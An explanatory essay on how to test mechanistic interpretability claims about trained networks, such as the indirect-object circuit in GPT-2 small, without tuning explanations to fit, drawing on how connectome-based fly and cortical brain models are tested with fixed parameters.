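# Testing mechanistic claims about trained neural networks without tuning the explanation to fit

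## Mechanistic claims and the places where tuning enters

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts and the steps they carry out. Its findings are mechanistic claims, which are claims about which parts of a network produce a behaviour and how. Researchers usually reach such a claim by repeatedly checking a draft explanation against the network and revising it, so the final explanation fits the examples they worked on but may not fit others. Statisticians have begun to raise this problem too. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, notes that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, which raises concerns about cherry-picking.

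### The parts of a network, and two ways to disturb them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations, arranged in layers that each work on the results of earlier ones. Its weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way for a particular input.

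Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that token and the earlier ones, then brings back a weighted mixture of the information stored there. The MLP transforms the information at each token separately. At the end, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the network gives it of coming next. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all.

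A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out a behaviour. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

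Researchers find out what depends on a part by interfering with it. Ablation replaces the part's activation with an uninformative value. Zero is the simplest choice, but later layers may rely on the part's average output as a constant, so many researchers substitute the average over a set of reference inputs. Activation patching replaces the activation with the one the same part takes on a different input. Suppose a network is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John". A researcher runs it again on a sentence in which Mary does the giving, then inserts one head's output from that run into the run on the original sentence. If this raises the probability of "John" relative to "Mary", the head was carrying information about who was giving the drink.

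### A circuit for the indirect object

That sentence comes from the best-known worked example in the field. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification, in which a sentence introduces two people, mentions one of them again as the giver, and stops where the other's name belongs. They generated sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 names, and found that the network gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task because its single-token answer is easy to score and its prompts vary along controlled dimensions. It reports an accuracy of about 80% for the network, presumably because its scoring requires more than ranking the right name above the wrong one.

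Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the 144 heads perform most of this computation. They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a refinement of activation patching that changes only the direct route from one head to another component and holds the remaining heads at their original values. They sorted the 26 heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
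|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Pass information about a name to the token that follows it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the repeated name, look back to its first occurrence and record where it was |
| Induction | 4 | Deliver the same signal by another route, with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, steer the name movers away from the repeated name (S is the subject, the giver) |
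| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push down the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if someone ablates the name movers |

### Where, in what role, by what algorithm

The indirect-object circuit is really three claims of increasing strength, and the evidence for them differs.

The weakest mechanistic claim is a location claim, in this case that the network chooses the name mostly in these 26 heads, at particular tokens. Ablation and patching provide direct evidence for or against it. A probe alone does not, because a network can hold information that it never uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that both brains and artificial networks contain information that an observer can decode but that plays no part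 in the behaviour being studied.

A role claim adds what each part does. For the name movers, the role is copying, which Wang and colleagues tested apart from the task. They passed the network's early representation of a name through a head's output weights, as if the head had attended to nothing else, and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. The name was there more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To find out what the S-inhibition heads' steering signal contains, they patched in those heads' outputs from altered sentences and measured the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one, which starts at 3.55. The difference fell to 2.45 when random names replaced the originals in the same order. It fell to −0.99 when the two names swapped places in the opening clause, meaning the wrong name had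 the higher logit. So the signal mainly carries the position of the repeated name and, to a lesser extent, which name it is.

Researchers can easily mistake evidence of location for evidence of role. In an example Hu and colleagues give from neuroscience, silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, yet the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect reflected the shock to downstream tissue as well as the region's own function. Neural networks pose a related problem. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads together, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. That ablation alone would have suggested that the name movers hardly matter.

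The strongest of the three is an algorithm claim, which describes the procedure that the parts carry out together. Here the procedure has three steps: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Duplicate token and induction heads detect the repetition, S-inhibition heads pass the result on, and name movers act on it. A claim this strong also implies how the network will behave on untested sentences. If both names occur twice, the procedure leaves no name to output, so the network should perform poorly, and Wang and colleagues found that it does.

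The algorithm claim also has the largest gaps. Wang and colleagues write that they skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and that they do not understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They left all MLPs out of the circuit, although the network cannot do the task when every MLP after the first layer is removed. The list of heads could be right even if several role labels are wrong, and correct labels would not show that the heads combine in the three steps described. A test that supports one of these claims therefore does not establish a stronger one.

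### Three places where tuning enters

Tuning is any adjustment made to improve agreement with data. In interpretability, researchers can tune the network, the measuring instrument or the claim.

A researcher could tune the network itself by continuing to train GPT-2 small with an added reward for routing names through the circuit's 26 heads. The circuit would then score better, but it would describe a different network from the one the researcher set out to explain. Wang and colleagues did not change the weights. Ablation and patching also change what the network computes, but only during a measurement, and they count as tuning only if someone chooses the form of intervention by checking which one makes the claim look best.

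Probes and sparse autoencoders have trained parameters. So do learned alignments, which match the variables of a hypothetical algorithm to directions in the activations, and learned masks, which select the parts of a circuit by optimisation. Training such a tool can make an explanation fit even when the network contributes little to the fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small demonstration with BERT, an older language model, whose weights were set at random so that it had learned nothing. A simple probe trained on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted better than chance whether a review was favourable. This is possible because the words of a review carry its sentiment, and the activations of a random network still contain information about those words.

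Researchers can also tune the settings of instruments that have no trained parameters. Wang and colleagues first tried ablating to zero, found the results noisy, and switched to averages over sentences with three unrelated names. They had good reasons for the switch, but they made it after seeing the results of zero ablation.

Tuning is hardest to notice in the claim itself, because nothing there looks like training. Researchers choose which parts to keep, where to set the threshold, what to call each part and which prompts define the behaviour. After the name movers were removed, many heads contributed a little to the right answer, and Wang and colleagues say that they "arbitrarily" kept eight whose effect exceeded 2%. They add that the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. They also labelled four heads as induction heads. Two of these passed a separate test on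 repeated strings of random tokens, and the paper describes the other two as "fuzzy", with attention spread over other tokens as well. The number of heads in the circuit also changed between versions of the paper, and the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 in the seven classes. A similar problem arises in methods that prune a network part by part, where two parts can tie for removal and the tie-break decides the published circuit. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes tie-breaking in a checklist for auditing circuits, and a toy explanation of the indirect-object task failed on that item.

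These decisions aren't misconduct. Discovery consists largely of making them, and Wang and colleagues are unusually open about theirs. But they leave a lot of room for different explanations, and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tried to measure how much. He ran automated circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task under 15,840 combinations of settings, varying the discovery method, the ablation, the corrupted inputs, the score, the size threshold and the prompts. Every setting came from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could have defended any of them. Of these combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers produced the behaviour and how widely it was spread. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the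 behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

Much of that disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only about layers, the figure fell to 27%, against 38% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the discovered circuits do carry information about the network. This is one author's study of one network and one task, and the surviving combinations disproportionately use a single scoring method. Wang and colleagues also worked by hand, with checks that no automated method in the grid applied. Mahale fixed his plan in advance and tuned nothing himself, but he measured how much freedom an analyst who does tune would have. An analyst who already favoured early or late layers could have found respectable settings to support that view.

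### Why a good fit after tuning is weak evidence

Suppose five measurements of a quantity *y*, taken at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, are 2.1, 3.9, 6.2, 7.8 and 10.1. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, and the best-fitting line, *y* = 0.05 + 1.99*x*, misses the measurements by up to 0.21. A fourth-degree polynomial has five adjustable numbers and passes through all five points exactly, so it fits the data better. However, the line gives 12.0 at *x* = 6 and 14.0 at *x* = 7, while the polynomial gives 17.1 and 35.4. If the measurements came from a process close to *y* = 2*x* with a little noise, the polynomial's prediction is far off just one step beyond the data.

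The fourth-degree polynomial's perfect score was uninformative because such a polynomial can pass through any five values at those five points. If the third measurement had been 60 instead of 6.2, the fit would still have been perfect. Roberts and Pashler's *How persuasive is a good fit?* made this complaint about theories in psychology. They argue that a close fit does not show how many outcomes the theory could *not* have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, or whether other outcomes were likely. Without this information, a reader cannot judge how much the fit should count.

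Choosing the parts of a circuit gives researchers a freedom similar to choosing the coefficients of a polynomial. There are more than 10²⁸ ways to pick 26 attention heads out of 144, and the choices of threshold and ablation method add more. Nobody searches them all, and a search that follows causal effects back from the output is far more constrained than a blind search. Still, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that when several incompatible explanations fit a network equally well, the chance of choosing a spurious one grows with the number of candidates.

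Fitting known data is not always a fault. The straight line was tuned to the same five points as the polynomial, and it did fine. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that fitting known data is a fault only when the method has no guard against overfitting, which means mistaking the accidents of one sample for a pattern. The line's simplicity was its guard, since a line with only two adjustable numbers could easily have failed to fit five measurements. For most mechanistic claims, no one can count the adjustable numbers, because they include judgements about labels and templates that leave no trace in the final circuit. The remaining safeguard is to stop adjusting the explanation and test it on new data.

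A frozen test is one that researchers run after they have fixed the network, the instrument, the claim and the pass mark, which is the score below which the claim fails. It requires dividing the inputs into discovery data, which researchers used to find or refine the claim, and test data, which had no influence on the claim, the instrument or the pass mark. For the indirect-object circuit, a frozen test would mean writing down the 26 heads, their tokens and roles, the reference sentences for ablation, the measure and the required score, and only then generating sentences of a kind that played no part in the search. The figure usually quoted for the circuit, 87% of the full network's performance, does not come from such a test, because Wang and colleagues measured it on sentences from the same templates in which they had found the heads.

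The pass mark belongs on the list because researchers can also weaken a claim after seeing the result. If they change "these heads perform the task" to "these heads contribute to the task", the failure disappears. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, set numerical pass marks before its analyses. According to the paper, a claim that misses its pass mark has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. Researchers can still revise a failed claim, but the data that exposed the failure then become discovery data, and the revised claim needs new data.

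In machine learning, "fine-tuning" usually means further training of a network's weights. Wang and colleagues did none, but they adjusted their ablation and their list of heads as they went. To test a mechanistic claim without fine-tuning in the sense that matters for evidence, researchers must keep the test method and the claim fixed, as well as the weights.

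## How models of brain circuits are tested with their parameters fixed

Neuroscientists already run tests that are close to a frozen test. They build a brain circuit model, a simulation of real neural tissue, from measurements of the tissue's cells and connections. They then keep the model's parameters fixed and compare its activity with results from experiments that were not used to build it. Much of the recent work is on the fruit fly, because researchers have used electron microscopy to measure the connectome of its brain, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses. Synapses are the junctions through which one neuron acts on another.

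A connectome lacks several values that a simulation needs, such as how strongly a synapse acts and how quickly a neuron responds. Modellers have to get these values from another source, and that source determines which later comparisons count as tests.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the fly connectome. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. Spikes, the brief pulses that neurons send one another, push the voltage up or down, and between spikes it leaks back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron sends a spike of its own, drops back to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. With *v* for a neuron's voltage in millivolts, *g* for its current synaptic input and *t* for time in milliseconds, the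 equations are

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20 and d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5.

When an upstream neuron spikes, *g* changes by *n* × *s* × *W*, where *n* is the number of synapses between the two neurons, *s* is +1 if the upstream neuron is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory, and *W* is the strength of a single synapse.

Nearly every value in the model comes from an outside source. The connectome supplies *n*. To set *s*, Shiu and colleagues used software that predicts each synapse's transmitter from electron-microscope images, and they treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites were predicted to release GABA or glutamate. The voltages and time constants come from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons. The exception is *W*, which they set at 0.275 millivolts. At that value, the equations imply that one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by at most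 about 0.04 millivolts, so about 160 excitatory synapses have to act together to make a resting neuron fire.

They chose *W* using the fly's feeding response. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis. They set *W* so that MN9 fires at roughly 80% of its maximum rate when sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second. MN9's response to sugar is therefore discovery data, and reproducing it doesn't count as evidence for the model.

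The choice of *W* could also have helped in their many other tests that concern MN9, but not much, because *W* scales every synapse in the brain by the same amount and a single number can't determine which neurons drive MN9. Shiu and colleagues also checked how much the exact value matters. Of the 164 predictions they could compare with experiments, the model got 91% right. Lowering *W* by 30% reduced this to 85%, and raising it by 30% reduced it to 88%. However, they adjusted the sensory input to compensate for these changes, and at the lower value water-sensing neurons became much less able to drive MN9.

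Shiu and colleagues compared their model with a null model, a version without the claimed mechanism. They made it by randomly reassigning the connection weights while keeping the overall distribution of weights the same. When sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every simulation with the real weights but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled weights. The comparison somewhat favours the real weights, because the team had chosen *W* to make those weights drive MN9 and describes no matching choice for the shuffled ones. Still, such a large difference makes it hard to argue that any brain with enough strong synapses would have done the same.

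### A screen of 106 cell types

The most demanding test of the feeding predictions used new data. Geneticists have bred a collection of flies that lets researchers target 138 cell types of the feeding region one at a time. Shiu and colleagues located 106 of these types in the connectome, and kept only the matches that two sets of researchers, using different methods, clearly agreed on. They made each cell type sensitive to light and switched it on with a laser in ten flies. They then scored whether the rostrum moved, without knowing which cell type they were looking at. In the simulation, they drove the same cell type at 50 spikes a second and counted any firing of MN9 as a prediction that the rostrum would move.

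| | Rostrum moved | Rostrum did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. That figure makes the model look better than it is, because most types don't move the rostrum, and guessing "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87%. The top row is better evidence. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and ten of them were among the 14 that moved the rostrum. A random choice of 11 would have included only one or two of those 14. The model missed the other four. Shiu and colleagues allow for the same imbalance in their overall score, which drops from 91% to 84% when the screen is excluded. The result also depends a little on the stimulation rate, and at 200 spikes a second the model produced five more false positives.

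Other comparisons used findings published before the model existed. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the simulation, all ten responded to sugar and eight drove MN9. Five of the ten are also necessary for the response to sugar. For three of those five, silencing the type in the simulation reduced MN9 firing by more than 20%, the researchers' criterion for necessity.

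A prediction about a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e is more telling because it was unexpected. These neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to it. In the simulation, they suppressed MN9. Shiu and colleagues then activated them in living flies, which became less likely to extend the proboscis towards a weak sugar solution. The model also predicted that Ir94e neurons, unlike bitter-sensing ones, would not block the response to a strong sugar solution, and this was also correct.

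These results depend on the model's assumption that glutamate always inhibits neurons, although in flies it can also excite them. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory, the suppression by Ir94e and bitter neurons vanished, and the false-alarm rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. An assumption with this much influence could easily have served as a hidden adjustable parameter. They justify it with earlier experiments and models, which is a better reason for adopting it than the improved score.

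### A second behaviour, and two misses

Shiu and colleagues had used feeding to set the value of *W*, so they used antennal grooming as an independent test. Flies groom their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there become active. Earlier experiments had traced the signal through two types of intermediate neuron, aBN1 and aBN2, to two types that carry commands out of the brain, aDN1 and aDN2. In the simulation, they activated 147 of the sensory neurons and then stimulated each of the 300 most active neurons in turn. Apart from aDN1 itself, only four could make aDN1 fire. Two of them were aBN1 and aDN2, and the other two had very weak effects.

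The simulation also predicted that one group of sensory neurons, JO-CE, would strongly activate aBN1 and that another, JO-F, would not. Calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow, gave the same result in flies. Synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups activate aBN1, since JO-CE connects directly to it by 103 synapses and JO-F by 78. JO-F probably fails to activate it because JO-F also excites three inhibitory neurons. Silencing these neurons in the simulation lets JO-F activate aBN1, but no one had tried this in a fly when the paper appeared.

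The model fails on two cell types in the feeding system, Phantom and Usnea, and these failures are as useful as its successes. Activating Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but has no effect in the model. The connectome data mark Phantom as inhibitory, and every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to inhibit. Shiu and colleagues suggest that in a real fly Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron that would otherwise suppress the pathway to MN9. Giving the simulated neurons some background activity might well fix this, but the modellers would be setting a new parameter after seeing which answer they needed.

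Usnea matters for feeding in real flies, but in the model it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The researchers suspected that the model fails here because it omits neuropeptides, a type of chemical signal. In Usnea cells only, they suppressed a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, and the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. Their explanation for Usnea therefore has some experimental support, while their explanation for Phantom is still a conjecture. They reported both failures and described the kinds of neuron for which the model is unreliable.

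### Training the unknown numbers on a task

Giving every synapse the same strength is a crude approximation. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) let the strength differ between pairs of cell types and found the values by training. Their model covers 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Each connection's weight is its measured number of synapses multiplied by a sign and by a scaling factor shared by all connections between the same two cell types. They took most of the signs from data on which genes each cell type expresses, and guessed the signs for a minority of cell types without such data.

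They calculated how far each assumption reduces the number of parameters that training has to find:

| Assumption added | Parameters left to fit |
|---|---|
| None: any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| The same wiring pattern repeats across the eye | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach only nearby columns of cells | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 pairs of cell types in the connectome connect | 55,185 |
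| Strength is proportional to the measured synapse count | 734 |

The 734 are 604 scaling factors, 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages. (One cell type counts twice, because the model splits it into two compartments.)

Lappalainen and colleagues trained them on clips from *Sintel*, an animated film that comes with exact data on how each part of the image moves. The simulated photoreceptors received the clips, and a second, small network had to estimate the motion from the activity of the model's neurons. This second network received the activity from only one instant at a time, so the fly model had to compare the frames. The model was tuned to this task without any recordings from real neurons, so the whole experimental literature was available to test it.

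They trained 50 models in this way and ranked them by their error on clips not used in training. The models ended up with different parameter values but similar errors. The researchers then compared the activity of neurons in the ten best models with results from 26 published studies.

Flies process brightening and darkening in separate channels, and experimenters had established for 32 cell types whether brightening or darkening raises the neuron's voltage more. The median response across the models matched the experiments for all 32 types, and the single best model matched them for 30. The models also reproduced the best-known finding about this part of the brain, which is that T4 neurons detect moving bright edges and T5 neurons detect moving dark edges, while the neurons that give them input do not respond selectively to motion.

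Lappalainen and colleagues knew the findings when they began, so these comparisons were not blind. The number of findings available for comparison was one attraction of modeling the motion pathways. Nobody fitted the 734 parameters to the recordings, but knowledge of the recordings could have influenced the choice of task or the grouping of neurons into types. Their untested predictions avoid this problem. One is that cells named TmY3 may detect motion by a route parallel to T4 and T5.

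### What each constraint contributes

Lappalainen and colleagues then removed the constraints separately, training 50 new models for most versions. In one version, they kept the connectome but gave the neurons and synapses random parameters, and trained only the network that reads out the motion. These models still predicted accurately which cells prefer brightening and which prefer darkening, but they did poorly on the direction of motion. The score of 32 out of 32 is therefore mainly evidence about the wiring and its signs, and little evidence that training found the right parameters.

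In other versions they kept the training but withheld part of the connectome, so that training had to fill the gap. The effects differed between predictions, which an overall score would have hidden. Predictions about brightening and darkening stayed accurate as long as the models had the measured signs. Predicting which neurons are selective for direction required data on which individual cells connect, but not on how many synapses connect them. Predicting each neuron's preferred direction required the synapse counts as well. Models given only which cell types connect, and not which cells, predicted neural activity poorly.

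Doing the task well did not guarantee the right mechanism, either. The 50 models fell into three groups according to the behaviour of T4c, a subtype of T4 that prefers upward motion in real flies. T4c preferred upward motion in the group with the lowest average task error, 5.297. It preferred downward motion in the second group, with an average error of 5.316, and had no preference in the third, with an average error of 5.357. The first two groups differed by less than 0.4% in error, but the cell types Mi4 and Mi9 had opposite preferences in them. In the upward group, Mi4 responded to brightening and Mi9 to darkening, as in real flies, while in the downward group these preferences were reversed. The existence of several internal mechanisms that produce the same behaviour is called degeneracy.

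If Lappalainen and colleagues had trained one model instead of 50, it might have fallen in the wrong group without their knowing. With an ensemble, an experimenter who knows that T4c prefers upward motion can discard the other two groups, and the remaining models then have the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. The T4c measurement becomes discovery data, but measurements of Mi4 and Mi9 can still serve as tests. Even in the best group, the models wrongly predict that a flash of light on a single facet of the eye raises the voltage of the cell type Tm4.

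The researchers suspected that the method works because each neuron in the fly connects to few others, which leaves fewer ways to perform the task. To check this, they built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, where they could know the right answer. They built 25 at each level of sparsity and treated each one as a brain to be modelled. For each, they trained a new network with the same wiring diagram on the same digits, then correlated the activity of corresponding neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. If the new network also had a noisy estimate of the connection strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every level. So in a densely connected network, the wiring diagram and the task leave much of the internal activity undetermined unless something is also known about the connection strengths.

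### Three models of mammalian cortex

Electron microscopists have mapped only small volumes of mammalian cortex, so people who model it rely more on averages and on data from several species. Their models also differ in which parameters are fitted.

Potjans and Diesmann's 2014 model represents about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses beneath one square millimetre of early sensory cortex. It has four layers, each with one excitatory and one inhibitory population, and uses the same simple neuron model throughout. Its main ingredients are the sizes of the eight populations and an 8 × 8 table of connection probabilities. These come mainly from cat visual cortex and rat somatosensory cortex, according to *Fast Simulations of Highly-Connected Spiking Cortical Models Using GPUs*. According to *NNMT*, a paper on a software toolbox for analysing such models, the firing rates that emerge are realistic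 for each population.

This model stands out for how many other people have used it. *Building on models* (Plesser, Davison and colleagues, 2025), a review that Diesmann co-wrote, counts 52 peer-reviewed studies that had built on it by March 2024. Other groups rebuilt it in different simulation software, and one joined two copies to study attention. Some groups also found limits. When Antonio Roque's group gave each population its own type of neuron, the network's spontaneous activity changed considerably. Researchers who extended the model to all the visual areas of a macaque's cortex had to make small changes to its connectivity to get reasonable firing rates, and some populations still fell silent or fired too much.

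Reuse of this kind puts a model in situations that its builders did not choose, and they cannot quietly adjust it each time. But the 52 reuses don't all count as passed tests, because some of the groups wanted a standard workload for comparing simulators and specialised chips, and the model can serve that purpose even if its biology is wrong.

A much larger model, of the somatosensory cortex of young rats, has 4.2 million neurons with realistic shapes and 13.2 billion synapses. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026) describe its anatomy in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, and Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) describe its electrical behaviour in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*. A model this large has many parameters that someone could adjust to make the whole network look right. To prevent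 this, once Isbister and colleagues have set a parameter at one biological level, they never change it to improve results at a higher one. For instance, they fit the strength of a synapse to the voltage changes that experimenters measured between pairs of neurons. If the full network then fires too much, they may not weaken the synapse.

At the level of the whole network, this rule leaves ten free parameters. They describe the input from brain areas outside the model, without which the first simulations produced no activity. Isbister and colleagues fitted these parameters to firing rates recorded in living animals, so the model's average firing rates are not predictions. They found that the fitted input to each population correlates strongly with an estimate of how many synapses from outside the model that population lacks. The fitting did not guarantee this correlation, so it is some evidence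 that the ten parameters represent the missing input. The team also recreated five laboratory experiments without changing the parameters between them. They state that they had used two of the five for calibration, so only the other three are tests.

Both papers report mismatches. One pathway from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, appears too weak in the model, and another too strong. Reimann and colleagues predicted where synapses form largely from where the branches of neurons come close to each other. The prediction matched electron microscopy data for one major class of inhibitory neuron but not for two others, which connect to their targets more selectively. They added the missing rules in a second version of the wiring and released both versions. Isbister and colleagues found that the inhibitory populations in the corrected version needed more outside input to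 reach realistic firing rates. The fitted input in the original version had been compensating for an error in the wiring that the good match in firing rates had not revealed.

Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, take the opposite approach and fit their model directly to neural recordings. The model represents mouse visual cortex with about 67,000 neurons of 19 types. Training changes the strengths of the connections between neurons but never adds or removes any. The model is trained to match the firing rates, selectivity and synchrony of neurons in mice that viewed either a grey screen or drifting gratings (moving patterns of stripes). Agreement with those recordings would prove little because the model is trained to match them, so the tests use stimuli that were not used in training.

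The trained models performed well at lower contrasts. As in real mice, two classes of inhibitory neuron changed their activity in opposite ways as the contrast changed. Ito and colleagues also compared the size of the models' responses to 118 natural photographs with recordings, using a score that rises as the model's distribution of values approaches the real one. The median score was 0.24 before training and 0.65 after it, not far below the 0.70 that the models reached for firing rates on gratings. Most of the improvement from training therefore carried over to a very different kind of image. However, the responses to photographs and gratings come from the same collection of recordings, so this tests the models on new stimuli but not on another laboratory's data.

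Ito and colleagues also trained ten models without a constraint that had kept synaptic strengths close to measured distributions. These models matched the recordings about as well, with scores that differed by 0.03 for peak firing rate and 0.04 for orientation selectivity, but their connections followed a different pattern. In the constrained models, excitatory neurons in the upper layers connected more strongly if they preferred the same direction of motion, whereas in the new models neurons with similar preferred orientations had weaker connections. Matching recorded activity therefore does not confirm that a model's connections are correct, even if the researchers did not change the model between training and test.

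### Redesign as a form of tuning

Sometimes a brain circuit model leads researchers to something in the brain they had not thought to look for. The corticostriatal model of Pathak, Granger and colleagues simulates the cortex and the striatum (a deeper region important for learning from reward) as they learn to sort visual patterns into categories. The activity of some neurons in the model predicted that the next answer would be wrong. The researchers went back to older recordings from monkeys that had learned a similar task and found neurons whose activity also predicted wrong answers.

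No one had noticed these neurons in the recordings, so no one could have designed the model to include them. The finding is therefore stronger evidence than another match to a familiar result. But the model may still have been tuned, since modellers seldom get a working simulation at the first attempt. Ito and colleagues recall that large models of this kind used to need extremely time-consuming manual adjustment just to keep their activity realistic. A team may also tune a model by changing the type of neuron, adding a connection or altering the learning rule until the simulated animal learns about as fast as a real one. Readers who see only the final design cannot tell how many versions came before it.

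Repeatedly redesigning a model weakens the evidence from the measures its designers were watching, usually learning speed and overall activity. It does less to weaken the evidence from an unexpected type of neuron. For that evidence, the more vulnerable step is the search through the old recordings, because researchers have to decide how well a neuron must predict errors to count as that type, and they should decide this before they search.

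### Practices that carry over

None of these models was tested with all of its parameters fixed, but together their builders developed six practices that researchers could apply to mechanistic claims about trained networks.

- Record a source for every parameter. Reimann and colleagues publish a table that gives the origin of the data and method for each step of construction and marks the ones they altered. A trained network's weights need no such entry, but the researcher's own choices do. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the threshold for backup name movers would appear as a judgement.
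- Separate the data used for building from the data used for testing, and label both. The statement that two of the five recreated experiments had served for calibration takes one sentence, and it changes how much the other three are worth. A paper about a circuit can state just as briefly which prompts its authors looked at while they were choosing the parts.
- Run shuffled controls, and give the shuffled version the same chances as the real one. If researchers chose a threshold or an ablation because it suited the real network, they should make that choice afresh for the control.
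- Fit an ensemble instead of a single model. For a mechanistic claim this means repeating the discovery procedure under other reasonable settings, as Mahale did, and reporting how often the same parts and roles come back. Where the results fall into distinct groups, as they did for T4c, the useful next step is to find a measurement that separates them.
- Compare the claim with many independent studies. The 26 studies of fly vision came from experimenters with their own stimuli and methods, who were not trying to help or harm this particular model. Mechanistic claims mostly face prompts written by the people who made the claim.
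- Publish the misses next to the hits, and keep the version that produced them. Because Shiu and colleagues left Phantom and Usnea in their results, anyone who uses the model knows to distrust it where neurons act by inhibiting others that are already active, or by releasing neuropeptides.

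## Why learned weights do not play the part of anatomy

The people who built the fly models had a connectome, a map of the brain's wiring that others had measured without using the activity the models would later predict. Good practice alone could not have given them this. The weights of a trained network narrow down the possible explanations much less than a connectome does, even though anyone who has the file can read every weight exactly.

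### What a connectome adds to a test

Someone who traces neurons through electron-microscope images of a dead fly cannot see which of them fire when a fly tastes sugar. The simulation by Shiu and colleagues could easily have picked the wrong cell types in their screen. Its ten correct predictions of movement count as evidence because nobody had fitted the wiring to those results.

Natural selection fitted the fly's wiring to its behaviour much as training fits weights to a task, but the two differ in how much they leave to be predicted. A connectome is incomplete, so a simulation has to add assumptions to it, and the result can disagree with the living fly. A network's weights are complete, so running the network with them is guaranteed to reproduce the behaviour, and this agreement is not evidence for any explanation. A mechanistic claim is a much shorter description of the network, such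 as 26 heads and three steps, and that description can be wrong. Many short descriptions are compatible with the same weights, and researchers have usually been watching the behaviour while choosing one.

Researchers can also use one animal's connectome to learn about other animals. The wiring in Shiu and colleagues' model came from one fly's brain and the behaviour came from other flies, so the predictions could succeed only if flies share much of their wiring. Nobody knows exactly how much they share. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) point out in their review, *Connectomes*, that only a handful of connectomes exist even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons.

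Finally, a connectome comes with cell types. Kyllmann and Keesey describe how anatomists sorted about 10,000 neurons of the fly's visual system into a few hundred types by their shapes and connections. Such a classification can lead to new predictions. Earlier work had divided a group of visual neurons called Dm3 into two subtypes. In the connectome, researchers found a third, and they saw that the branches of each subtype line up with an axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. From the connections between these subtypes and three other types of neuron, researchers predicted that these cells help the fly see shapes and edges, and recordings from living flies later confirmed the prediction.

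GPT-2 small has no comparable list of parts. Its 144 attention heads share one design and differ only in layer and weights. Wang and colleagues' seven classes describe what the heads do on indirect-object sentences, so they aren't independent evidence about how the network handles those sentences.

| | Connectome | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Images of tissue, without data on activity | Training that rewards the behaviour |
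| In another individual | Largely the same | Different for every seed |
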